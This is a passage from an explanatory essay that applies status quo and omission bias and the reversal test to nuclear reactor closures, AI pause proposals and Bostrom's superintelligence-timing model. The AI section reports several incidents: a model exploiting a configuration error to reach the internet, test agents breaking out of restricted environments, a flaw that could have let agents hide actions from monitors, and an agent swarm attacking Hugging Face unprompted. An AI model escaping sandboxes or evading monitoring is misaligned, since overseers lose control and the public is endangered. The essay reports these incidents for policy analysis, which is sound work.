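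But in the spring of 2011, governments did not know whether their own plants shared the faults that had led to the accident. LBC's *World's largest nuclear reactor restarts for first time since Fukushima disaster* notes that investigators later blamed the accident on the poor safety culture of the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, and criticised the company for colluding with the safety authorities. If the authorities had been colluding with the company, their approval was weak evidence that any Japanese plant was safe. A short pause at the plants most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis could therefore have been worthwhile even if years of closure were not. The accident gave less reason to doubt the safety of German reactors, which had different owners and regulators and were in no danger from a tsunami.

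### What the death tolls leave out

Besides causing deaths, a nuclear accident may leave tens of thousands of people without their homes and a region without its farms and fisheries. LBC reports an estimated cost of 22 trillion yen for the Fukushima clean-up, or roughly €120 billion at the exchange rate of early 2026. If that were the whole cost of an accident, Germany's closures, which cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, would have to prevent one every 15 to 40 years to be worthwhile.

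A worse accident could cost ten times as much. Closure would then pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 150 to 400 years. The global record suggests a lower rate, of one every 750 years. If the true rate is three times as high, or one every 250 years, closure is worthwhile at the lower estimate of its cost but not at the higher one. The German decision therefore looks much less unreasonable when evacuation and lost land are counted than when only deaths are, but justifying the decision still takes pessimistic assumptions about both the size and the frequency of accidents.

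The best objection to comparing energy sources by their average death rates is that an average based on two severe accidents is a poor guide to a third, which might be far worse, for instance if the wind carried the fallout over a large city. However, the possibility of a very large accident does not make the threshold zero, because a nuclear accident would not ruin humanity.

The estimates also depend on what Germany would have built otherwise. If closing reactors prompted it to build extra wind and solar farms, the closures caused less pollution in the long run than a comparison of existing plants suggests. If Germany would have built those farms anyway, they could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. In either case, the harm from closure should fall as the grid gets cleaner, because a reactor that displaces wind power prevents little pollution, so an estimate of 1,100 deaths a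 year for the 2010s should not be projected unchanged into the 2030s.

Public distrust is harder to quantify. He and Tanaka concede that restarting reactors to avoid blackouts might have led to political instability. Fear and anger harm the people who feel them, and a government that ignores them may lose the cooperation it needs in an emergency. But it can also address distrust by replacing the regulator or publishing inspection results, which would cause fewer deaths than leaving people without air conditioning in a heatwave.

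As with the suspended vaccine, a simple reluctance to act cannot explain either country's decision. A more likely explanation is that some deaths are more visible than others. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) points out that people accept scattered risks more readily than concentrated ones. Road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, yet plane and train crashes provoke stronger emotions. Coal smoke kills people one at a time, of diseases that also have other causes, and no minister has to answer for any particular death. The published German study also discusses a likely role for behavioural biases, and finds that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

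### When closed became normal

Once the plants had closed, anyone who wanted to restart one had to justify it. This hardly mattered in Germany, because the owners began dismantling the reactors. Japan kept many of its reactors operable, and in July 2012 a utility restarted one at Oi to ease the power shortage around Osaka. By June 2026, 15 of Japan's original 54 reactors had restarted, though owners had permanently retired many of the others.

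The largest nuclear plant in the world, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, is on the coast north-west of Tokyo and belongs to TEPCO. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami did not damage it, but all seven of its reactors had stopped by 2012. Reactor No. 6 passed its safety tests in 2017. In 2021 the nuclear regulator banned TEPCO from operating it because of serious safeguarding problems, and lifted the ban in 2023. The company restarted the reactor on 21 January 2026.

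An alarm soon forced the operators to stop the reactor again. It went back online on 9 February, but another alarm on 12 March interrupted power generation for ten days until the company traced the problem to a damaged part. Commercial operation began on 16 April, nearly two months late, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. These stops were easy to justify because each was short and likely to reveal the fault.

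The years of waiting before that are harder to assess. Some of the delay was justified, because a company that cannot protect its plant properly should not be running it. But while a reactor is closed, nobody has to show each year that keeping it closed is still justified. A running reactor, by contrast, has to stop for regular inspections. Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* reports that No. 6 will run until its next one, in April 2027. These inspections are sensible, but they mean that a Japanese reactor ends up closed unless people repeatedly decide to restart it.

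*Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance* (Proctor, 2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, is pushing for more restarts during a global oil crisis, and that work on restarting the fleet was continuing in September 2026. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO is not expected to restart No. 7 before 2030 and may retire the other five reactors, according to Mediafax's *Japonia repornește cea mai mare centrală nucleară din lume*.

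The studies of deaths after 2011 give only limited support to these restarts. They measured the effects of losing 30% of the country's electricity in little more than a year. Japan has since had time to find other supplies, and people no longer face the same pressure to switch off their air conditioning. Restarting a reactor in 2026 therefore probably saves fewer lives than keeping it open would have in 2012, though the oil crisis may have narrowed the difference.

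### Opposing both closure and restart

Somebody living near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa might have opposed closing the plant in 2012 and then opposed restarting it in 2026. The reversal test applies because the number of running reactors can go up or down, though the 14 years between the two judgements complicate it. This person first preferred seven running reactors to none, and later none to one. Both times they preferred the existing number, which is what status quo bias would produce.

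They may have a good explanation, because several relevant facts have changed. The official findings about TEPCO's safety culture and the ban of 2021 are reasons to think an accident at its plants is more likely than people believed. Another power company has since falsified earthquake data during a safety screening, so passing such a screening is weaker evidence of safety. Doing without the plant also costs less now that other supplies are available.

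Other facts could not justify the change of mind. The plant is in an earthquake zone, but this person wanted to keep it open after an earthquake had already damaged it in 2007. TEPCO has fitted filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions, both based on lessons from Fukushima. These changes favour restarting because they should make an accident less likely or less harmful.

Spent fuel is a less clear case. Yamaguchi reports that the cooling pool of No. 6 is 88% full and that Japan has no viable plan for permanent disposal. This is a reason not to produce more waste, but it would be an equally good reason to close a reactor already running.

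We can avoid the complication of the 14-year shutdown by asking whether Japan would be right to close No. 6 today if it had been running all along, with the same safety equipment and owner. Someone who would close it thinks the plant does more harm than good and can defend that view with facts about TEPCO or the alternatives, so they are not favouring the status quo. Someone who would keep it open but still opposes the restart has to find a relevant difference between a reactor that has kept running and one that is about to run again.

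An idle reactor does differ from a running one. Equipment that has stood idle for 14 years may fail when it starts up, experienced operators may have left, and restarting costs money. But these are transition costs, and TEPCO had already paid for the safety equipment, one of those costs, by the time it restarted the reactor. If the remaining costs are small compared with the value of the electricity, they cannot justify treating the two reactors differently.

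People who supported the closures and now support restarts can defend the change by appealing to option value. They can argue that Japan was right to stop its reactors until it knew more, and to restart them once it had better equipment and stricter checks. This defence is stronger for Japan than for Germany, which gave up the option of restarting its reactors when it dismantled them. It is also stronger for a pause of a year or two than for one of 14 years, because most of the lessons from Fukushima were available long before 2026.

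Someone who supported closing the plants and still opposes restarting them passes the reversal test easily, because they favor fewer reactors in both cases. They still have to show that preventing accidents is worth giving up the electricity.

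## Calls to halt or slow AI: is stopping a way of doing nothing?

An idle Japanese reactor stays idle unless people decide to restart it, whereas companies keep building more capable AI systems unless somebody stops them. Keeping AI as it is now would therefore take a large and lasting intervention, even though a halt may sound like leaving things as they are.

### From a six-month pause to a slower pace

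In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked companies to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it. Yet the organizers of a debate on pausing AI later that year could not find anyone to defend that exact proposal, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten). Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause would have changed little.

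The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it will happen "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the strong precautionary principle does. But it applies to a single technology that might cause human extinction, so it is closer to the rule that Taleb and colleagues proposed for activities that threaten global ruin. The condition about public support is stricter than either rule, since the public might reject a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe.

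In 2026 some prominent proposals aimed to slow AI rather than halt it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a call that appeared in July, gave the idea its name. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took it up in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for having changed his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

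Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators working inside every leading AI company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who can observe a company but do not slow it down. Slowing down depends on others, including an American government willing to exempt the companies from competition law.

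In November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A few hours later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

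### Who is choosing, and from what starting point

If "status quo" means the existing state, it is a world with today's AI, and building stronger AI is the act that changes it. If it means the default course, it is a world in which AI keeps improving, and halting development is the act. The two meanings also differed in the case of the approaching hurricane. But nobody makes a hurricane, whereas the default course of AI consists of things people do, such as buying chips, hiring researchers and starting training runs.

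Whether a halt is an act therefore depends on who is choosing and what is already under way. A company can prevent a new model by omission, if it never starts the training run, or by action, if it stops a run in progress. For a legislature, the omission is letting development continue, because companies will carry on unless it intervenes.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and conclude that "the stakes are too high to accept inaction". By inaction they mean letting development continue, and the word is accurate for the governments they hope to persuade. An AI company could just as accurately say that it wants governments to do nothing. Neither description shows which choice is safer, just as calling a ban on a drug a return to normal doesn't show that the ban is harmless.

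### Eleven days at OpenAI and six weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them move between systems and reach the live internet.

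OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

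The pause had option value because it was short and produced information that OpenAI used. That information came from the tests, so a company that left its computers idle for 11 days without testing would have learned nothing.

Anthropic's pause followed no such incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. In the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he puts the delay at six weeks or more and says its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.)

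UA.News reports that during the delay Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company also began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. He promised to extend the delay in pretraining if security and safety had not improved enough by January.

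*Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post from Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause happened. Outsiders did not see the original start date and will not see the new one. The company also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before it went public. The post concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because its share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic has now begun to give independent evaluators access to the company, and they could check such claims in future.

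Omissions are harder to observe than actions. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but a decision not to start a training run looks the same from outside as never having planned one. If a halt has to cover rivals who distrust one another, each will want proof that the others are not training in secret.

### What a worldwide halt would take

If one company stops alone, the world gains little time. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

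Their draft agreement therefore starts with the United States and China and extends to as many countries as possible. It limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Several well-known models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

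To enforce the limits, governments would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (common AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would check for secret projects by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then go further.

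The agreement also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without being monitored. If a government signed the agreement and did nothing more, the agreement would stop working. Even with the restrictions on research, inspectors would have to keep looking for chips and hidden projects throughout the halt, which might last decades.

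The proposal acknowledges that it would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead, burden industry and create new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The agreement would require inspections around the world, so the existing state of AI is harder to preserve than an old college, which mainly needs repairs.

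### Which way omission bias would push

If legislators have the omission bias found in the vaccination experiments, they will more readily excuse harm from AI they failed to restrain than equal harm from a restriction they imposed. The bias would then favor letting development continue. Even a legislator who wants AI to stay as it is might not act to keep it that way, because the experiments that separated status quo bias from omission bias mostly found that reluctance to act was stronger. This is an inference from small experiments on hypothetical choices, and none of the experiments was about AI or had legislators as subjects.

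The same bias could make voters want a halt and elected officials slow to impose one. To a voter who regards building AI as the act, harm from a new model seems worse than the harm of going without it.

The law can also change what counts as doing nothing. A regulator that hesitates lets training go ahead if companies may train any model it has not forbidden, but holds it up if they need approval first. The draft agreement requires approval for medium-sized training runs. Amodei's outline would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, so the regulator would have to act to stop a release. Astral Codex Ten predicts that regulators who have to approve AI will block good things along with bad ones, as American drug regulators have. Someone who thinks AI might end in ruin may find that acceptable, but the default written into the law could then matter more than the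 evidence about any particular model.

An incident can overcome the reluctance to act. OpenAI paused after a model got out of its restricted environment, and the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei that AI should slow down. Similarly, people expected a football coach to change the team after a defeat. But if restrictions can pass only after a disaster, they will come too late to prevent it.

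### The reversal test and the pace of progress

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for questions about human intelligence, so the applications to AI that follow extend their method and are not their own claims. The test's result depends on which quantity it is applied to.

One such quantity is the pace at which AI improves. Amodei thinks it should be slower, and some investors think it should be faster. Neither is defending the present pace, so under the test only people who reject both a slower and a faster pace have to justify their position. The present pace results from competition, investors' money and the supply of chips. Nobody chose it for its effects on humanity, so it would be a coincidence if it struck the best balance of safety and benefit.

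A single country can have a good reason to keep its present pace. If it slows down alone it falls behind, and if it speeds up its rivals may do the same, so the present pace could be a local optimum for that country. That doesn't make it a local optimum for the world, because if every country slowed by the same proportion, none would lose its place. Someone who also opposes a coordinated slowdown needs another reason, such as the cost of enforcing it.

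Another possible reason is what AI researchers call a compute overhang. If governments restrict training but chips keep improving, companies will have much more computing power when the restriction ends, and AI may then improve in one jump instead of gradually. Gradual improvement is probably safer, because people can find and fix problems in weaker systems first. This is a serious objection to a six-month pause, but a weaker one to a slowdown that also limits the supply of chips or that governments lift in stages.

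The present pace is also changing. UNN reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If AI helped little a few years ago, anyone who thought the pace was about right then and still thinks so has approved of two quite different speeds. They may have a reason, such as AI having sped up safety research by just as much. Without one, they seem to favor whatever pace is current.

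### The reversal test and AI's capabilities

The other quantity is how capable AI is. Here the test puts the burden of proof on people who oppose stronger AI but would not give up the AI we have. The draft agreement fits this position, since it stops AI from advancing but leaves existing models in use. A few participants in the 2023 debate wanted to return to AI weaker than GPT-4, so they pass the test.

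Supporters of the agreement can answer the test by appealing to the risk of ruin. Humanity has survived today's models, and nobody knows whether it would survive much more capable ones. Amodei's worry about the Hugging Face attack fits this answer. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

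The same attack weakens the explanation, because it suggests that AI at about the present level is not clearly safe. The newest models have existed for months or less, so our survival is much weaker evidence about them than about natural dangers. A supporter of the agreement could reply by appealing to transition costs: existing models may be dangerous, but removing them would disrupt the work of everyone who relies on them. Scher and colleagues similarly describe letting existing chips and models remain as a compromise between what would work best and what governments might accept, and they admit that they may not have found the right balance.

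The agreement would let people keep using DeepSeek-R1 but would stop anyone from training a new model with as much computation. Improvements in training methods can explain this difference, which at first looks like pure status quo bias. A new model trained with the same amount of computation would be more capable than R1, so the limit has to be below the scale of existing models to hold capabilities near their present level.

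### A chip shortage that ends

The double reversal test can help separate people's views about pace from their views about intervention. Suppose an earthquake destroys several factories that make advanced chips, and AI progress falls to half its former speed. Governments could offset this by paying for new factories elsewhere. Some years later, the original factories reopen. If governments built the extra factories, AI will now improve faster than it did before the earthquake, unless somebody closes them. If they did not, progress will return to its old speed, unless somebody holds it back.

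| Offset the shortage? | When the old factories reopen | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Keep the extra factories | Faster progress may be good even without an earthquake |
| Yes | Close the extra factories | The old pace is best, which needs an explanation |
| No | Let progress speed up again | Intervention is bad, whatever the pace |
| No | Hold progress at the slower pace | Slower progress is better |

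If the factories cost a lot to build, the first pair of answers is weaker evidence than it looks, as with an expensive gene therapy. The last pair fits people who want AI to slow down, whose answers are consistent.

Someone who gives the third pair of answers accepts slow progress when an earthquake causes it and fast progress when the factories reopen. Unless they refused to offset the shortage only because new factories cost too much, they cannot easily claim that slow progress is a disaster in itself. They may be showing omission bias, but they may also have a good reason to treat an earthquake and a treaty differently, since an earthquake slows every country without inspections, surveillance or the threat of sanctions. The cost of enforcing a treaty also recurs every year, unlike an ordinary transition cost. The disagreement is then about whether governments can slow AI without excessive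 burdens, not whether a slower pace would be good.

### Whether standing still is possible

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), argues that people in rich countries have lived through an unusually stable period and that it is ending. He thinks that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and that we should still go ahead with it. On this view, people who want to halt AI are trying to keep a stability they would lose anyway.

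Alexander replied in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that being unable to predict what will happen is no reason to expect it to go well. This is right, but uncertainty alone does not show that AI will go badly either. Cowen's point about stability still holds, because wars, pandemics and new weapons would keep changing the world even without stronger AI.

Alexander agrees with that much. In Astral Codex Ten he puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thinks that without AI, humanity has at least a 50% chance of being dead or well on the way to economic and political collapse within a century. He worries most about engineered diseases. But he thinks a short, well-designed pause could make AI much safer while adding little to the other risks, so he does not conclude that AI should go ahead at full speed.

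His figures give a rough limit on how long a worthwhile pause could last. Suppose that the other dangers carry a total risk of exactly 50% over a century, with the same risk every year, that safe AI would end them, and that all the bad outcomes are equally bad. A pause is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI enough to make up for the extra years of exposure to the other dangers.

| Length of pause | The 20% risk from AI must fall below |
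|---|---|
| 1 year | 19.4% |
| 5 years | 17.2% |
| 30 years | 1.5% |

A pause of more than about 32 years would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe. A much longer pause could be worthwhile if collapse is not nearly as bad as extinction, or if the other dangers grow slowly. Alexander expects them to take a few generations to become critical. Still, on assumptions like his, a pause of a year or two needs to reduce the danger from AI only slightly to be worthwhile, whereas a halt of several decades has to remove most of it.

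### The lives that delay might cost

The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), claims that slowing AI at all will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Amodei shares the hope that AI will save lives. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He calls for a slower pace even though he expects delay to do serious harm.

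Andreessen is right that a ban is an act. A government that stops a company from developing a cure does more than fail to save the patients. But if causing deaths by blocking AI is wrong, so is causing them by building it recklessly, and most of the people a superintelligence might kill have not agreed to the risk. Moral rules against doing harm therefore weigh against both choices, and it still matters how likely each is to cause deaths.

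The number of lives lost to delay also depends on what is slowed and by how much. When one company delays a model by six weeks, its competitors continue, so any cure is probably delayed only slightly. A worldwide halt would lead to far more deaths from delayed cures. The draft agreement permits specialized systems such as self-driving cars, and could permit some medical ones, but it would prevent any advances that require more capable general AI.

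Scher and colleagues say that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and compare it with the much smaller risks that the nuclear industry must avoid. They list the drawbacks of a halt but do not weigh them against that figure. By the decision-threshold formula, a halt that eliminated a 10% risk would be worthwhile if extinction were more than nine times as bad as losing AI's benefits during the halt. If the halt removed only half the risk, extinction would have to be more than 18 times as bad. Anyone who counts future generations will think it is far worse than that. The answer is less obvious on a person-affecting view, for which Bostrom published estimates in 2026.

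### A pause that nobody lifts

Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, warned that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intend. Astral Codex Ten summarizes his examples of supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. Germany's nuclear shutdown is similar, since the first closures in March 2011 were supposed to last three months. Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would either collapse, letting AI suddenly catch up with years of progress in chips, or require ever harsher international pressure.

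Some moratoriums are temporary. Biologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments soon resumed them under safety rules, and OpenAI resumed training after 11 days. But OpenAI stood to profit from resuming and decided for itself when conditions were good enough. An international body set up to prevent superintelligence would have less reason to declare its work finished.

Alexander doubts that a pause could last forever, because training AI will eventually become too cheap for governments to prevent. In a forecasting tool that put transformative AI in 2040, he found that even drastic limits on computing power delayed it to 2070 at the latest. He still has some worry that a pause could become permanent. He suggests that people a century ago would have thought only a police state could stop house building in California, yet California has nearly stopped it without becoming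 one.

The conditions for ending a halt are therefore as important as those for starting it. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once a research field has a record of solving alignment problems over several years, there is agreement that the methods work, and strong controls against misuse are in place. They leave the details open. If no achievable result would count as success, the halt has no option value, just as waiting to build a dam has none if the government would never build it.

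Governments could reduce this danger by letting the halt expire unless they renew it, as some legislatures do with ordinary laws. Neglect would then restart AI development instead of prolonging the ban. That might be a good rule for a halt meant to reduce unemployment, because a government could correct a mistaken restart, but it is a poor one if restarting too early might be fatal. Governments could instead be required to vote regularly on whether to continue the halt, with the existing rules staying in force until they decide. This would protect against an accidental restart, but it would also let a useless ban continue during a deadlock.

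### Now or later

Many people who favor a pause at some point would rather wait, partly because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. On this view, the best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous.

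People who want to pause soon reply that nobody will recognize that moment. Governments need time to negotiate and to locate the chips, and AI would keep improving meanwhile. Scher and colleagues add that a late halt is harder to enforce, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Waiting to learn more is therefore closer to letting a problem get worse than to keeping things as they are, since some of the options disappear during the wait.

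Opponents of an early pause also fear that it would use up political support that governments will need later. If nothing terrible seemed imminent, the public might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. But a first pause could also make the next one easier, because governments would have tested their inspections and shown that stopping is possible. The pandemic suggests that either could happen, since governments learned to respond quickly but many people came to resent the restrictions.

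The pauses of 2026 support part of the case for acting soon, because they show that a company can stop training at short notice, use the time well and start again. They do not show that governments could halt training at a rival's secret data center. That depends on the inspections and chip records in the draft agreement, which governments could begin setting up before deciding whether to halt anything. They would have paid for some unnecessary monitoring if the danger proved to be small, but they would not have to begin by searching for the chips if it proved to be large.

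## Superintelligence compared to risky surgery: Bostrom's model of delay

How long to wait before building superintelligence depends partly on what people lose with each year of waiting. Nick Bostrom, who devised the reversal test with Toby Ord, has tried to calculate this loss for people now alive. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026, version 1.0), he takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the length and quality of existing people's lives. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, for later work. The paper was new in February 2026, when Marginal Revolution quoted its abstract (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

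### Why forgoing superintelligence is not safe

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person who declines to play roulette is safe from the gun, whereas people who decline superintelligence go on dying, at about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. In answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Some eight billion people are alive now, but without superintelligence nearly all of them will, by default, be dead within a century.

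Bostrom prefers to compare superintelligence to surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might live several more months without an operation, with a small risk of dying each day. A bypass operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient may also want to wait for a more skillful surgeon, but could die first. Superintelligence could similarly kill everyone, or it could cure diseases and reverse aging. It might also help prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

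The surgery comparison is right about the baseline, since both the patient and humanity are in danger if they do nothing. Whether the operation is worth the risk depends on how its risks and benefits compare with those of doing nothing.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. A person whose risk stayed there would live for about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Compared with never launching it, launching now raises life expectancy if

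(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%.

The decision threshold from the beginning applies here, with years of life in place of deaths. Forgoing a superintelligence that would have been safe deprives each person of 1,360 years (C), and launching one that kills everyone deprives each person of 40 (H). The threshold, C / (C + H), is then 1,360 / 1,400, or 97%.

The general version uses four symbols. The yearly risk of death is m0 before superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before and q1 after. At a constant yearly risk m, life expectancy is 1/m, so a life without superintelligence is worth q0/m0 and a life after a successful launch is worth q1/m1. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, or

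x < 1 − (q0 m1) / (q1 m0).

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

In the working paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if people develop superintelligence reasonably soon. In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes only that this "becomes plausible". The second wording is more accurate, because the arithmetic, though simple, depends on the assumed figure of 1,400 years.

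### How long to wait

People can also launch superintelligence later, after more work on safety. In Bostrom's model, this work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die at the same rate.

Suppose the risk is now 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current value. Launching today gives people an expected 700 years. Waiting a year raises this to 770 for those still alive, but about 2.5% will have died, so the average is about 752 and waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 15%, launching gives 1,190 years and waiting another year gives only about 1,182, because there is less risk left to remove and more to lose by dying first.

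The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress, written as a continuous rate (for a cut of 10% a year, r is about 0.105). If the risk is already below this level, people should launch at once. The following delays come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
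|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 0.1% | At once | At once | At once | At once | 58.1 years |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

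Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. When safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at any risk below about 69%. When it removes 90% a year, they should wait until the risk falls to about 1%, but that takes two years or less. Long delays occur at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to reduce the risk quickly.

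A short delay in this table doesn't mean that the launch is safe. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model is after 9.4 years, when there is still a 19% chance that everyone will die.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

In the plain model, a year of life in the thirtieth century counts the same as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also applies a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. This lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97% to about 44%.

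He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to launch. If the improvement is large enough, discounting can even favor launching sooner, since impatient people don't want to wait for a better life.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the total value of a life to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics, so that doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable.

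This table compares the delays for the four versions when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Version of the model | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also with life twice as good after launch | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also with diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

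Discounting changes the results modestly at this rate of progress, but much more when progress is slow. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once in the plain model and to wait 29 years in the version with discounting.

The allowance for diminishing value is also fairly weak. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling the rest of their life, while many people would want much better odds.

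Bostrom considers a stronger view, on which people gain little from living much beyond 70. This would make the best delay significantly longer, mainly because the young would be risking a normal lifespan for a much smaller gain. He rejects the view, arguing that people may tire of life in old age only because it now brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that many old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would value living past 1,200.

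### Too many deaths too soon

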